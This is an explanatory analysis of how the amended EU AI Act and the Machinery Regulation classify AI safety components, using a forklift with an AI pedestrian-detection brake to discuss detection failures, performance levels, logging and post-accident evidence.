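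Lawmakers also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) makes the exclusions binding but narrower than in the recital, covering only AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of assistance, automation and the other functions. A provider therefore cannot have a pedestrian warning excluded by calling it "driver assistance". The recital alone might support that argument, but a recital cannot override an article.

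Under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite the exclusions. That provision does not mention property, so an automation system whose failure could wreck a machine but injure nobody may fall outside the definition, even though Article 3(14) still refers to property.

Article 6(1c) concerns outside checks for reasons other than health and safety. For example, a forklift with a wireless link may need a check by a notified body under the law on radio equipment. If that check covers only interference with other radio signals, it does not make the forklift's AI high-risk. This reduces the risk that one machine falls under two sets of AI rules.

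Article 2(2) of the AI Act lists Article 6(1) among the provisions that apply to machinery, but not these three paragraphs. They almost certainly apply anyway, because they explain the terms used in Article 6(1).

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both tests in detail. The Commission published them on 19 May, more than three months after the 2 February deadline reported in the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. A consultation ran until 23 July. *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. Even the final guidelines will not bind the Court of Justice.

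The draft quotes the old definition, but it explains "safety function" in nearly the same words as recital 7. Negotiators had agreed on the amendment less than two weeks earlier, and the consultation document in ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high risk AI systems* confirms that the draft considers the changes. The Commission should therefore be able to keep most of the draft's examples.

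The main evidence for the purpose test is the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A company can't describe its system as a convenience in the manual while advertising that it reduces accidents. Safety functions include detecting dangerous situations and detecting wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone.

The provider has less control over the result of the failure test, because it depends on how the machine is built and what happens when the AI fails. Failure includes missed detections, false alarms, delays and a gradual loss of performance. A merely theoretical danger does not meet the test. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is unrelated to safety, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

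This classification depends only on the AI Act's definition of "safety component". The European Union's Machinery Regulation also uses the term, but for parts, including software, that companies sell separately. An AI brake that a manufacturer builds into its own forklift can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act without being one under machinery law.

### Which products need an outside check

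Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body must always assess products in Part A of Annex I, but manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they follow suitable harmonised standards. Because of this option, one could argue that the law does not "require" an outside check for Part B products.

The European Commission rejects this argument in its draft. It treats self-assessment that depends on harmonised standards as equivalent to an outside check, so an AI safety component can be high-risk in a product from either part. According to Recital 20 of the amending regulation, the high-risk classification does not oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body where product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards. This supports the Commission's view because the clarification would be pointless if the self-assessment option itself took the product out of the high-risk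 class. Lawmakers had already taken the same position in the EU's 2025 regulation on toys, which the Commission cites.

Recital 20 and the matching rule in Article 43(3) of the AI Act refer to Section A products. For example, a toy manufacturer may self-assess a toy that contains high-risk AI only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's core requirements. The European Parliament's research service notes that most of those standards do not exist yet.

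For machines, the Machinery Regulation governs the choice of procedure, but the practical result could be similar. Once the Commission adds AI requirements to Annex III, a Part B manufacturer that wants to self-assess will need standards that cover those requirements too. Until machinery standards on AI exist, the AI Act's standards can give a presumption of conformity with the new requirements. But they may be too general to allow self-assessment, which depends on standards for the specific category of machine. If no suitable standards are ready in August 2028, the manufacturer will have to use a notified body, even though the classification does not require one.

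### Four AI systems under the test

#### A collision-avoidance brake

An AI system that brakes a forklift when it detects a person ahead passes the purpose test because it is meant to prevent injury, like the European Commission's example of a camera that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. It would still pass if the manufacturer advertised it as protection for goods, because the test also covers risks to property. The system probably passes the failure test too, since braking suddenly for no reason could throw the driver or the load forward.

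#### A camera that only alerts the driver

Another forklift has a camera that sounds an alarm when someone is behind the truck but cannot stop the truck. If the manufacturer sells the camera to prevent collisions, the camera has a safety function, even though the driver has to react. A camera that recognises only pallets, and that the manufacturer sells to help drivers place them faster, has no safety function.

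The failure test is harder to apply here. The Commission's draft defines endangerment as "an increase in hazard". The manufacturer could argue that when the alarm fails to sound, the driver is no worse off than in a truck without a camera. That argument is weaker if drivers have learned to rely on the alarm and check behind them less often, and it does not hold if the camera replaces a direct view to the rear.

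The provider's description therefore matters more for the camera than for the brake. The description must still be consistent with the manufacturer's other documents. If the manufacturer's risk assessment for the truck lists the alarm as a measure against running people over, the manufacturer cannot easily deny that the alarm has a safety purpose.

#### Predictive maintenance of a press

An AI system can measure vibrations in a metal press to predict when parts will wear out. If such a system monitors a conveyor motor to avoid lost production, it is not a safety component, because its purpose is efficiency and its failure would cost only money.

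The result changes if the AI monitors the brake that stops the press from closing on a worker's hands. Detecting wear in that brake is a safety function under the Commission's draft. Even if the provider described the product only as a way to reduce downtime, the failure test could apply, because a missed warning might leave a worn brake in service. Much would depend on the press, since an independent device that stopped the machine whenever its brake became too slow would make a missed warning much less dangerous.

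A provider would not avoid Article 6(1) just by selling the prediction as an online service, because the European Commission considers that the article can apply to add-ons and remote services as well as to built-in AI.

#### A robot's path planner

A path planner works out how a robot arm should move from one point to another. If a wrong path could make the arm strike a worker, Article 6(1b) makes the planner a safety component, even if the provider accurately describes its purpose as faster production, which is on the list of exclusions. The provider's best defence is a separate safety controller that reliably stops the arm before it reaches anyone, because an error in the planner then no longer endangers people.

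#### Which of the four are high-risk

The AI must be a safety component, and the product must also need an outside check. Part B of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists certain hand-loaded presses for cold metalworking, but the annex does not list forklift trucks or industrial robots as such. The annex also covers machines with built-in AI that ensures a safety function, but only if the AI is "self-evolving". That term is disputed and may exclude models the manufacturer froze before sale.

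| AI system | Safety component? | Outside check under the Commission's reading? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake that the truck maker develops and builds in | Yes | Only if self-evolving | Disputed for frozen models |
| Person detector for such a brake, sold separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in camera that warns of people | Yes | Only if self-evolving | Disputed for frozen models |
| Wear monitor for the brake of a listed press | Yes | Yes | Yes |
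| Path planner without a safety function, in an unlisted robot | Yes, if an error could injure someone | No | No |

AI that monitors wear in a small press will have to meet the new requirements, but AI that moves a robot arm among workers may not. This is because the AI Act relies on machinery law to determine which products are dangerous, and Annex I lists most machines by type, whatever their AI does. The failure test therefore adds little for machines outside the listed types. The path planner is a safety component under that test, but the entry for built-in AI covers only systems that ensure safety functions.

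The Machinery Regulation's existing rule on errors in the control logic would still apply to the robot. But the workers would not be protected by the additional requirements of the delegated act, for example on training data or incident reporting.

### Whether lawmakers narrowed the definition too far

industriAll Europe wrote to Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's negotiators, on 6 May 2026, just as the talks were ending. In the letter, industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), the federation warned that any further narrowing of the definition risked "de facto deregulation" of AI that affects workers' safety. It argued that automation creates new problems between people and machines, especially where workers have little say in design and risk assessment.

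Lawmakers, by contrast, wrote in Recital 7 that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and could make more systems high-risk than their dangers justified. The definition was unclear, since the Act did not explain "safety function". The claim that it could cover too many systems has less support, because the recital names no system that the old wording wrongly covered.

The amendment narrows the purpose test, but probably not by much. For example, an AI system might slow a robot arm to save energy and also happen to make collisions less severe. Under the old wording, a union could have argued that the system performed a safety function in practice. Now the provider's purpose, saving energy, decides. The system would not meet the failure test either if its failure merely returned the arm to a normal speed that was already safe. Few systems are likely to reduce risk only by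 accident, and those whose failure creates a real danger to people remain safety components.

In their commentary for Social Europe, Ståhl and Romani warn that "any further restriction" of the definition could leave the forklift brake outside the high-risk class. They do not mention that an amended definition had taken effect two weeks earlier. The new wording clearly still covers the brake. If the delegated act does not, the likely reason is that the truck maker built the brake in and froze its model before sale.

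The unions could therefore achieve more by asking the Commission to expand Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission can add categories by delegated act if their risks justify it, and could include built-in AI whose failure may injure someone, whether or not the model still learns. Manufacturers would object to the cost of more outside checks, but the Commission could limit that cost by having notified bodies examine only the AI, as they do under the existing entry for built-in AI.

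## An AI emergency brake on a forklift truck

The forklift in the Social Europe commentary is imaginary, but manufacturers already sell similar systems. According to Transport Journal, Hyster offers a rear-facing forklift camera that detects pedestrians. One version only gives alarms, and another also slows the truck. In *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers*, Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues (2026) counted 92 companies supplying such detection technology in 2024. They then interviewed seven suppliers in Canada about how the products work and where they fail.

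### From the sensor to the brake

An AI emergency brake repeats the same steps many times a second. A camera takes an image and passes it to a detector, usually a neural network trained on thousands of images in which people have marked every pedestrian. The detector draws a box around each shape it classifies as a person and gives the box a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the software estimates the person's distance, tracks them from image to image and calculates whether the truck is about to hit them. If it is, a controller applies the brake.

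The manufacturer has to choose the threshold. A low threshold detects more people but makes the truck brake for traffic cones, and a sudden stop can throw the load forward. The suppliers told Gauthier and colleagues that too many alarms were the main reason customers asked for changes after installation. Raising the threshold is one way to reduce alarms, but it makes the detector miss more people.

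Some systems use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites with a lidar on its front. The software groups the measured points into objects of any kind, tracks them and predicts their movement. It then checks for a possible collision, using the truck's speed, its deceleration and a minimum safety distance. After an emergency stop, the truck waits for an operator. The system does not need to recognise that an object is a person, so an unusual posture should matter less. But an ordinary warehouse truck works within centimetres of racks and pallets. A detector that reacts only to people is attractive mainly because a brake that reacted to every nearby object would make such a truck unusable.

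Even if the software recognises every person correctly, the truck may not stop in time. Suppose it travels at 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h, and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second without losing its load. It then needs 2.25 metres to stop once the brake engages. If the software waits for several images before braking and the brake takes a moment to engage, the delay may be half a second. The truck covers another 1.5 metres in that time, so its total stopping distance is 3.75 metres, and it could hit a colleague who steps out from behind boxes 3 metres ahead. The cause would be the truck's speed or the layout of the aisle, and better training data would not have prevented the collision.

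### How detection fails

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, point out that detectors can miss people without any warning. This happens in Ståhl and Romani's story. When the software misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty aisle.

#### Hidden bodies and unusual postures

A detector can miss a person who is only partly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors trained on street scenes and compared their miss rates when particular joints were hidden and when they were visible. The difference averaged 21 percentage points for the hips, knees and ankles, 12 points for the arms and shoulders, and 5 points for the head. In a warehouse, a loaded pallet can hide a person's hips, knees and ankles.

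Radio tags worn by workers avoid this problem, because a reader on the truck can detect them through many obstacles. A tag could have revealed the colleague behind the boxes before a camera could. But everyone on the site has to wear one, and metal objects can interfere with the signal.

Posture also affects detection. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with the same simulated workers, first standing and then in postures taken from real images, including kneeling and bending. The detector found 54.6% of the standing workers and about 17 percentage points fewer in the other postures. Crouching people also look smaller, but when the researchers repeated the test on 130 workers with the height of the figures matched, a gap of 18 to 25 points remained. The team had fine-tuned the detector on only 200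 images, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to commercial products, but the comparison between postures is informative.

The same study, from a company whose robots operate on solar construction sites, shows how a gap in training data can arise unnoticed. Kneeling and bending workers made up only about 2% of the examples in the company's image library. This was partly, it seems, because an automatic quality filter was discarding them, though nobody had decided to leave them out. Depending on which of four measures was used, these examples passed the filter between a quarter and two thirds as often as others. The checks on data in Article 10 of the AI Act could reveal such a gap.

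#### Clothing, light and unfamiliar places

Protective suits and bulky loads can make a worker look unlike the people in the training images. A laser scanner (lidar) may also fail to detect someone dressed in black, according to *Prévention des collisions engins — piétons*, a paper from the French safety institute INRS by Tihay, Lamy and colleagues.

The suppliers in the Canadian study also reported weaker performance in low light, fog and heavy snow, and with a dirty lens. Many recommend adding radar or a thermal camera. Some AI cameras need up to 30 seconds to start after the driver switches on the vehicle, so a driver who sets off at once has no protection until the camera starts. Buyers may not learn about these limits, because technical specifications on detection limits and training are often missing or inconsistent.

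A detector that performs well in one place can do badly in another. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) applied a widely used detector to video from two cameras that looked down on pedestrians from above. It found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in the other. A forklift's camera sits much lower, but its height and angle also differ from those in most training images. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports a similar problem with a farm vehicle, where one method of classifying camera images seemed to work on test data but did less well in the field. Lidar did not easily solve the problem, because a pedestrian only 10 metres away produced few measured points.

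Runtime monitors could flag some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Zimmermann and colleagues built one that compares the detector's internal data with the output of a larger, general vision model and rejects images in which the detector has probably missed someone. On a standard set of photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people without the monitor and 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. A forklift could slow down and warn the driver whenever the monitor rejected an image, but the detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images.

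### Performance levels and detection rates

Engineers usually express the reliability of a machine's safety functions as a performance level under the standard ISO 13849-1. Each level stands for a range of dangerous failures per hour. The manufacturer determines the level a safety function must reach by assessing how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it.

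| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Minimum average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | About 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains how a designer calculates the level. The designer classifies the system's architecture, mainly by how much redundancy it has, and uses component data to estimate the average time until each part fails dangerously. The designer then estimates what share of these failures the system would detect itself, and must also check that a single cause, such as overheating, is unlikely to disable both redundant parts. Together, these values give the number of dangerous failures per hour.

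The method works well for the brake's relays, valves and wiring, which wear out or break at rates that engineers can estimate. But a detector can miss a kneeling worker without any component having broken, and the method does not cover this error because the calculation counts no failure and a self-test finds no fault. A second camera with the same AI model adds little protection, because it will probably miss the same worker. ISO 13849-1 does require measures against software errors, but these concern the development process and do not produce a detection rate.

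#### A worked example

Suppose a truck has a person in its path 5,000 times a year, and its AI brake recognises the person 99.9% of the time. The brake would fail to recognise a person five times a year. Suppose also that the truck's control system has one dangerous failure per million hours, the highest rate level d allows. In 2,000 working hours a year, it would have 0.002 dangerous failures, or one every 500 years.

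The five misses are encounters in which working equipment fails to recognise someone, while the 0.002 failures are faults in the equipment, whether or not anybody is near the truck. Their ratio therefore does not show that the detector is 2,500 times worse than machinery law allows.

An hourly failure limit can be converted into a limit per encounter if one knows how often the truck needs the detector. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes a method for this, based on IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety-related sensors. The simplest form of the method divides the hourly limit by the number of encounters per hour. The truck has 2.5 encounters an hour, so a limit of one failure per million hours would allow one miss in 2.5 million encounters.

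A manufacturer could not easily prove such a rate by testing. To be 95% confident of it, it would need about 7.5 million encounters without a miss, which is a year's work for 1,500 trucks. Even then, the result would hold only for sites and people like those in the test. Published detection rates are far from this level. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), four detectors missed on average between 9% and 12% of pedestrians in road scenes, and 4% to 5% of those in the foreground. However, these rates are for single images, and a truck's camera takes many images of the same person.

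#### Two attempts to combine the figures

One way to use those extra images is to count a person as missed only if the detector overlooks them several times in a row. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues tried this at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026), using ceiling cameras meant to stop a robot arm when someone approaches. On a deliberately difficult set of 2,520 images, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 marked people, or about 25%. The team aimed for level b, with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that the chance of missing someone in nine consecutive images is below 10⁻⁵, if the misses are independent.

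Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious condition. Someone who crouches to tie a shoelace, one of their own examples, is still crouching nine images later. The calculation also mixes units by comparing a probability per nine images with a limit per hour. At 25 images a second, an hour contains 10,000 groups of nine. If someone stood in the area for the whole hour, the detector would miss them in all nine images of a group about 0.04 times on average, roughly 4,000 times the limit. The complete system may do much better, since it has three cameras and a conventional motion detector as a fallback, but the nine-image rule does not show that it reaches level b.

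*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) handles the units correctly. It describes a system that predicts where a person near a robot arm will move and stops the arm if the two could collide. The researchers multiply three values: the number of safety checks per hour, the probability that a prediction is wrong, and the probability that a wrong prediction leads to a contact the system had ruled out. To estimate the third, they replayed the wrong predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot and found four dangerous cases. The result is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the range for level d.

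That figure depends on the test conditions. The simulated person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, and all the test movements came from one person in a laboratory dataset. Thumm and colleagues call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for level d, because the standard also requires a suitable architecture and their system has no redundant hardware. A forklift would be harder, because their system can treat an image without a person as abnormal only by assuming that someone is always nearby, and a truck's camera films empty aisles for much of the day.

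#### The driver's part

A missed detection leads to a collision only if the driver also fails to stop. Suppose the driver alone would hit someone once in 100,000 encounters, or once in 20 years. If the brake misses one person in 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to the driver's, the truck would hit someone once in 20,000 years. So a brake that falls far short of level d could still make the truck much safer.

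But drivers and cameras struggle in some of the same situations, such as a dark aisle or a person half hidden by a pallet. If the brake missed half of the people the driver fails to notice, the interval would be only 40 years, even with an overall detection rate of 99.9%. Workers therefore need to know how the brake performs in encounters that drivers find difficult, which an average rate can hide.

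The brake's role also matters. If the manufacturer or employer relies on it to justify higher speeds or fewer barriers between trucks and pedestrians, workers lose protection they were counting on whenever it fails to brake for someone.

### Accidents and evidence of prevention

Accident statistics show that machines moving among workers are a serious hazard, but they are not detailed enough to single out accidents involving AI. Eurostat (2024) reports that 27.4% of fatal accidents at work in the EU in 2022 resulted from losing control of a machine, a tool, or transport or handling equipment, a category that includes much more than forklifts.

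*Arbeitsunfallgeschehen 2024* (2025), a report by DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, puts transport trolleys and forklifts in one category. In 2024 they were involved in an estimated 32,652 accidents that killed someone or left them unable to work for at least four days. Ten people died, and 399 injured workers or bereaved families began to receive compensation such as a pension. The category accounted for just under 5% of all such accidents and deaths at work.

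Neither Eurostat's category nor the German data identify AI as a cause. DGUV records what the injured person was doing, what went wrong, which object was involved and how the injury happened, but it has no entry for AI. If a brake failed to recognise a pedestrian, the accident would probably be recorded as a loss of control over a vehicle. These statistics therefore cannot show whether AI has caused accidents.

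*Serious and fatal collisions between mobile equipment and pedestrian workers in Quebec* (Burlet-Vienney, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) analyses investigation reports on 34 fatal collisions between 2013 and 2023. In 88% of them, the operator did not know that the pedestrian was there. The machine was reversing in 21 cases, and 21 accidents happened in its starting phase. A reliable detector could have helped in many of these cases, although a camera that takes 30 seconds to start might have missed some of them. Hydraulic shovels and dump trucks delivering earth, which differ from warehouse trucks, accounted for 16 of the deaths.

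The study did not observe detectors preventing accidents, so it is evidence only of their potential. Ung, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and Adoption of AI-Based Camera Systems for Pedestrian Detection*, came closer to observing this by studying twelve machines with AI cameras on active construction sites, including six telehandlers, which lift loads much as forklifts do. People on the sites said the cameras had helped them avoid collisions and damage. They also reported missed detections, false alarms and, where the system could intervene in the machine's movements, abrupt stops. Some operators trusted the system too much, some preferred to rely on their own eyes, and some drove off before the camera was ready.

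Neither Canadian study compares accident rates with and without AI detection, so neither shows how many accidents such systems prevent. Serious collisions are rare on any one truck, so a useful comparison would need a large fleet over several years. Insurers are in a good position to make this comparison if they start recording which trucks have such a brake.

### One truck model under four sets of rules

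Suppose a manufacturer launches a driver-operated forklift with an AI emergency brake in December 2026 and sells more identical trucks in March 2027 and September 2028. The manufacturer trained the brake's detector itself, froze it before sale and built it into the truck. The last column of the table assumes the AI Act had remained as it was in 2024.

Much depends on how the disputed term "self-evolving" in the Machinery Regulation is read. The broad reading includes the frozen model, while the narrow reading is limited to models that continue to learn in use.

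| | December 2026 | March 2027 | September 2028 | September 2028 under the 2024 AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Directive 2006/42/EC | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation, with the Commission's delegated act if it is on time | Machinery Regulation and AI Act |
| What the manufacturer must test | The truck and its brake, without specific rules for AI | The same, plus protection against corruption and attack | Broad reading: also the new AI requirements. Narrow: as in March 2027 | Broad reading: also compliance with Articles 9 to 15. Narrow: as in March 2027 |
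| Records | Technical file | Technical documentation and a five-year software log. Broad reading: also safety decisions, for one year | Broad reading: also whatever AI logs the act requires. Narrow: as in March 2027 | Broad reading: also automatic logs, for at least six months. Narrow: as in March 2027 |
| Notified body | No | Broad reading: yes, for the AI. Narrow: no | Broad reading: yes, for the AI. Narrow: no |

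#### December 2026

The manufacturer can do its own assessment of the truck, because ordinary forklifts are not on the directive's list of especially dangerous machines. Faults in the hardware or software and errors in the control logic must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must keep a technical file with its test results, but the truck does not have to record what its detector does. Ståhl and Romani's near miss, with its missing record, could therefore happen lawfully today.

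#### March 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies to each truck, so units sold from 20 January 2027 must comply even though the model has not changed.

On the narrow reading, the manufacturer updates its documentation and keeps selling the truck. On the broad reading, it needs a notified body's approval for an AI system that it had been selling without any outside check, and it must have that approval by 20 January or stop selling new units. It would have to apply well before that date, even though nobody has settled which reading is correct.

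#### September 2028

If the delegated act applies on time and the broad reading is correct, the brake will have to meet requirements that reflect the AI Act's. Under Article 9, for example, the manufacturer would set test measures and thresholds in advance. A threshold of 99.9% would mean little unless the delegated act or a standard specified whether it applied to images or encounters. The Commission could ask for results per encounter, with separate figures for people who are kneeling, partly hidden or poorly lit. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend reporting detection rates for each important group of postures.

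The manufacturer would stay under the March 2027 rules if the act were late, or if the Commission exempted models already on sale. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer would stay under them in any case, because the brake would not be high-risk.

#### The AI Act as it stood in 2024

On the broad reading, Articles 9 to 15 would have applied to new trucks from 2 August 2027, a year before the current deadline. The 2024 text exempted unchanged systems only if they were on the market before 2 August 2026, so a model launched in December 2026 would not have been exempt. If lawmakers had postponed the requirements but left machinery in Section A, the later cut-off would have exempted this truck. Instead, the delegated act may cover it.

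EUROGIP expects the move to spare manufacturers from needing separate conformity assessments for the AI and the complete machine. This truck would not have needed two assessments under the 2024 Act either, because Article 43(3) made the AI requirements part of the procedure under machinery law. A single notified body could have checked both the AI and the machine if it had the necessary competence in AI.

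On the narrow reading, the 2024 Act would not have classed the brake as high-risk, because machinery law would not have required an outside check of it. The move to Section B would then make no difference to this truck, and the commentary's story would illustrate a gap that existed before the Digital Omnibus.

If the manufacturer instead buys the person detector as a separate safety component, the detector is high-risk on either reading. Its supplier would have had to comply with Articles 9 to 15 under the 2024 Act, and will now have to follow the delegated act. Two trucks with identical software could therefore be subject to different AI rules, depending on whether the truck maker developed the detector or bought it.

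## After an accident: records, employers' duties and liability

In the Social Europe commentary, nobody can find out why the AI brake failed, because the truck kept no record. Nobody was hurt, but suppose the driver had braked a moment later and the truck had broken the colleague's leg. A labour inspector would want to know why the brake did not engage, the workers' safety representative would want to prevent another accident, and the colleague would want compensation. All three would need much the same evidence, but EU law gives them different access to it.

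### What a useful record would contain

Ståhl and Romani name three possible causes: the sensors, the training data and the AI system itself. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the camera images from the seconds before the collision, the detector's confidence scores, the software version and the time of any brake command. If the colleague does not appear in the images, the problem is the camera or its position. If the colleague is clearly visible, the investigator can run the same version of the detector on the same images. If it misses the colleague again, the model is the likely cause, and the investigator could then check whether the training data included too few similar people. If it detects the colleague, the fault probably lies in a later step, such as the distance estimate or the brake.

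A log can easily lack this information. To save storage, a truck might keep images only when its AI detects someone, so it would have no image of a person the AI missed. A better design would save the last half minute of images whenever the driver brakes hard.

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 12, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, requires automatic logs that help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, so the provider of a brake would have to decide which events are relevant. A log that left out every pedestrian the system missed would be hard to reconcile with Article 12, but the article does not expressly require images.

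Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26), and providers must give authorities access to them on a reasoned request (Article 21). None of these articles gives the driver, the injured colleague or the safety representative a right to see the logs. If the AI Act had still applied directly and the brake had been high-risk, there would probably have been a record, but the people in Ståhl and Romani's story would have had to ask someone else what it contained.

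Under the monitoring duty in Article 72, a truck maker might learn from several warehouses that its detector often misses kneeling people, and retrain it. Article 73 requires the provider to report each serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a link to the AI or a reasonable likelihood of one. It generally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. It must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence, because a remote update could replace the software that failed.

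Articles 72 and 73 both depend on information from the workplace. Article 26 requires an employer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. But the Commission's mandate for machinery names Articles 72 and 73 and not Article 26, so a truck maker could have a duty to report accidents without any assurance that employers will tell it about them. The maker could require buyers to report accidents under its sales contracts, or have its trucks send it data automatically.

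### What an investigator can obtain

If the employer bought the truck in March 2027 and the accident happened that June, the inspector would have to rely on the EU Machinery Regulation without the delegated act. The useful records would be the five-year software log and, if the AI counts as "self-evolving", the one-year record of safety decisions.

Both records are "exclusively" for a national authority that checks conformity, usually the one that supervises products. A different body may investigate workplace accidents. In Sweden, the Work Environment Authority does both jobs. Elsewhere, an accident inspector may have to ask the product authority to request the data, although national law may also allow the inspector to examine or secure the truck.

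The authority can also request the technical documentation, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years after placing the truck on the market. Its right to the source code may be less useful, because the regulation defines source code as the currently installed version of the software, in a form that people can understand. A neural network consists largely of numerical parameters that nobody can read that way, so the manufacturer might argue that the trained model is not source code. If the manufacturer has updated the truck's software since the accident, the installed version is no longer the one that failed. The authority's best answer would be that manufacturers must provide all information necessary to demonstrate conformity, whatever its form.

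If a notified body examined the AI, the Member State can request the results. The notified body needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report to anyone else, including the injured colleague.

Machinery law also requires manufacturers to act if they have reason to believe a truck does not comply. They must correct, withdraw or recall it, and immediately inform the authorities if it presents a risk. Because this duty depends on non-compliance, a manufacturer whose detector missed one pedestrian could say that the detector had performed within its stated limits and that there was nothing to report. Article 73 of the AI Act would require a report if the accident caused serious harm and had a likely link to the AI, even if the truck complied. A duty modelled on Article 73 would therefore give authorities information that they may not receive today.

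### What employers must do

Article 26 of the AI Act is the main source of employers' duties when they use high-risk AI. It partly overlaps with two older laws. The Framework Directive, 89/391/EEC, sets out employers' general duties on health and safety, and the Work Equipment Directive, 2009/104/EC, adds rules for the machines and tools that workers use. Both set minimum requirements, which national law implements and may exceed.

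| Duty in Article 26 | Under the two directives | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Provide suitable equipment, maintain it and inform workers how to use it safely | Close |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Train workers who use the equipment | Partial |
| Ensure relevant and representative input data, where the employer controls them | No specific duty | None |
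| Monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk | Keep equipment safe throughout its working life and inspect it in certain cases | Partial |
| Inform the provider and authorities of risks and serious incidents | Report accidents to authorities under national rules | Partial |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Keep records of accidents and inspections | None for AI logs |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system | Inform and consult them about new technology | The directives go further |

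The directives are strongest on consultation. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk system, while the Framework Directive requires it to consult them on how new technology and the choice of equipment will affect safety. A safety representative could use that consultation to ask for trucks that save images after hard braking. The directives' duties apply whether or not the AI is high-risk, so the dispute over frozen models does not affect them.

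The Work Equipment Directive also requires traffic rules where machines move around a work area, and organisational measures to keep pedestrians out of their way, so an employer cannot remove the barriers in a warehouse merely because its trucks have an AI brake.

The directives are weaker on problems specific to AI. After an accident, a mechanic might test the brake, find that it works and return the truck to service, even though its detector still misses kneeling people. Article 26 would require the employer to monitor the AI's operation and assign someone competent to oversee it. That person could collect drivers' reports of missed detections and take trucks out of use.

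An employer's risk assessment also depends on what the manufacturer discloses. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. If the Commission leaves this requirement out of the delegated act, employers may have to assess the brake without knowing when it is likely to fail.

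Member States could replace much of the protection lost when Article 26 stops applying to machinery, because they may still regulate how employers use machines. A government could oblige employers to keep the logs a truck already produces, show them to safety representatives and tell the manufacturer about missed detections. It could not use this power to make manufacturers add a logging function that the regulation does not require.

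### What a safety representative can obtain

Under the Framework Directive, representatives with specific responsibility for safety can see the employer's risk assessment, its list of accidents and the accident reports it draws up for the authorities. They can propose measures to the employer and must be able to submit observations during inspections. The accident list covers injuries that keep someone off work for more than three working days, so it would include the broken leg, but not the near miss in the original story.

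The directive does not give them access to the manufacturer's files or the AI's logs, but two provisions of machinery law can help. The truck must be able to show which safety software it is running, so a representative could note the version before anyone updates it. The truck must also let users test its safety functions, where applicable, and come with test procedures where appropriate. The representative could ask the employer to run such a test safely, with a dummy in the colleague's position.

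Near misses can also affect future rules, because the data the Commission uses to decide which machines need stricter checks include serious "close calls". But neither directive expressly requires employers to record near misses. Incidents like the one in Ståhl and Romani's example could happen many times without the Commission learning of them, unless unions or national authorities collected the cases.

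### What an injured worker can obtain

The colleague could first use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to access data about themselves. This right should cover any identifiable images of the colleague that the employer or manufacturer still holds, but it does not cover the truck's technical documentation.

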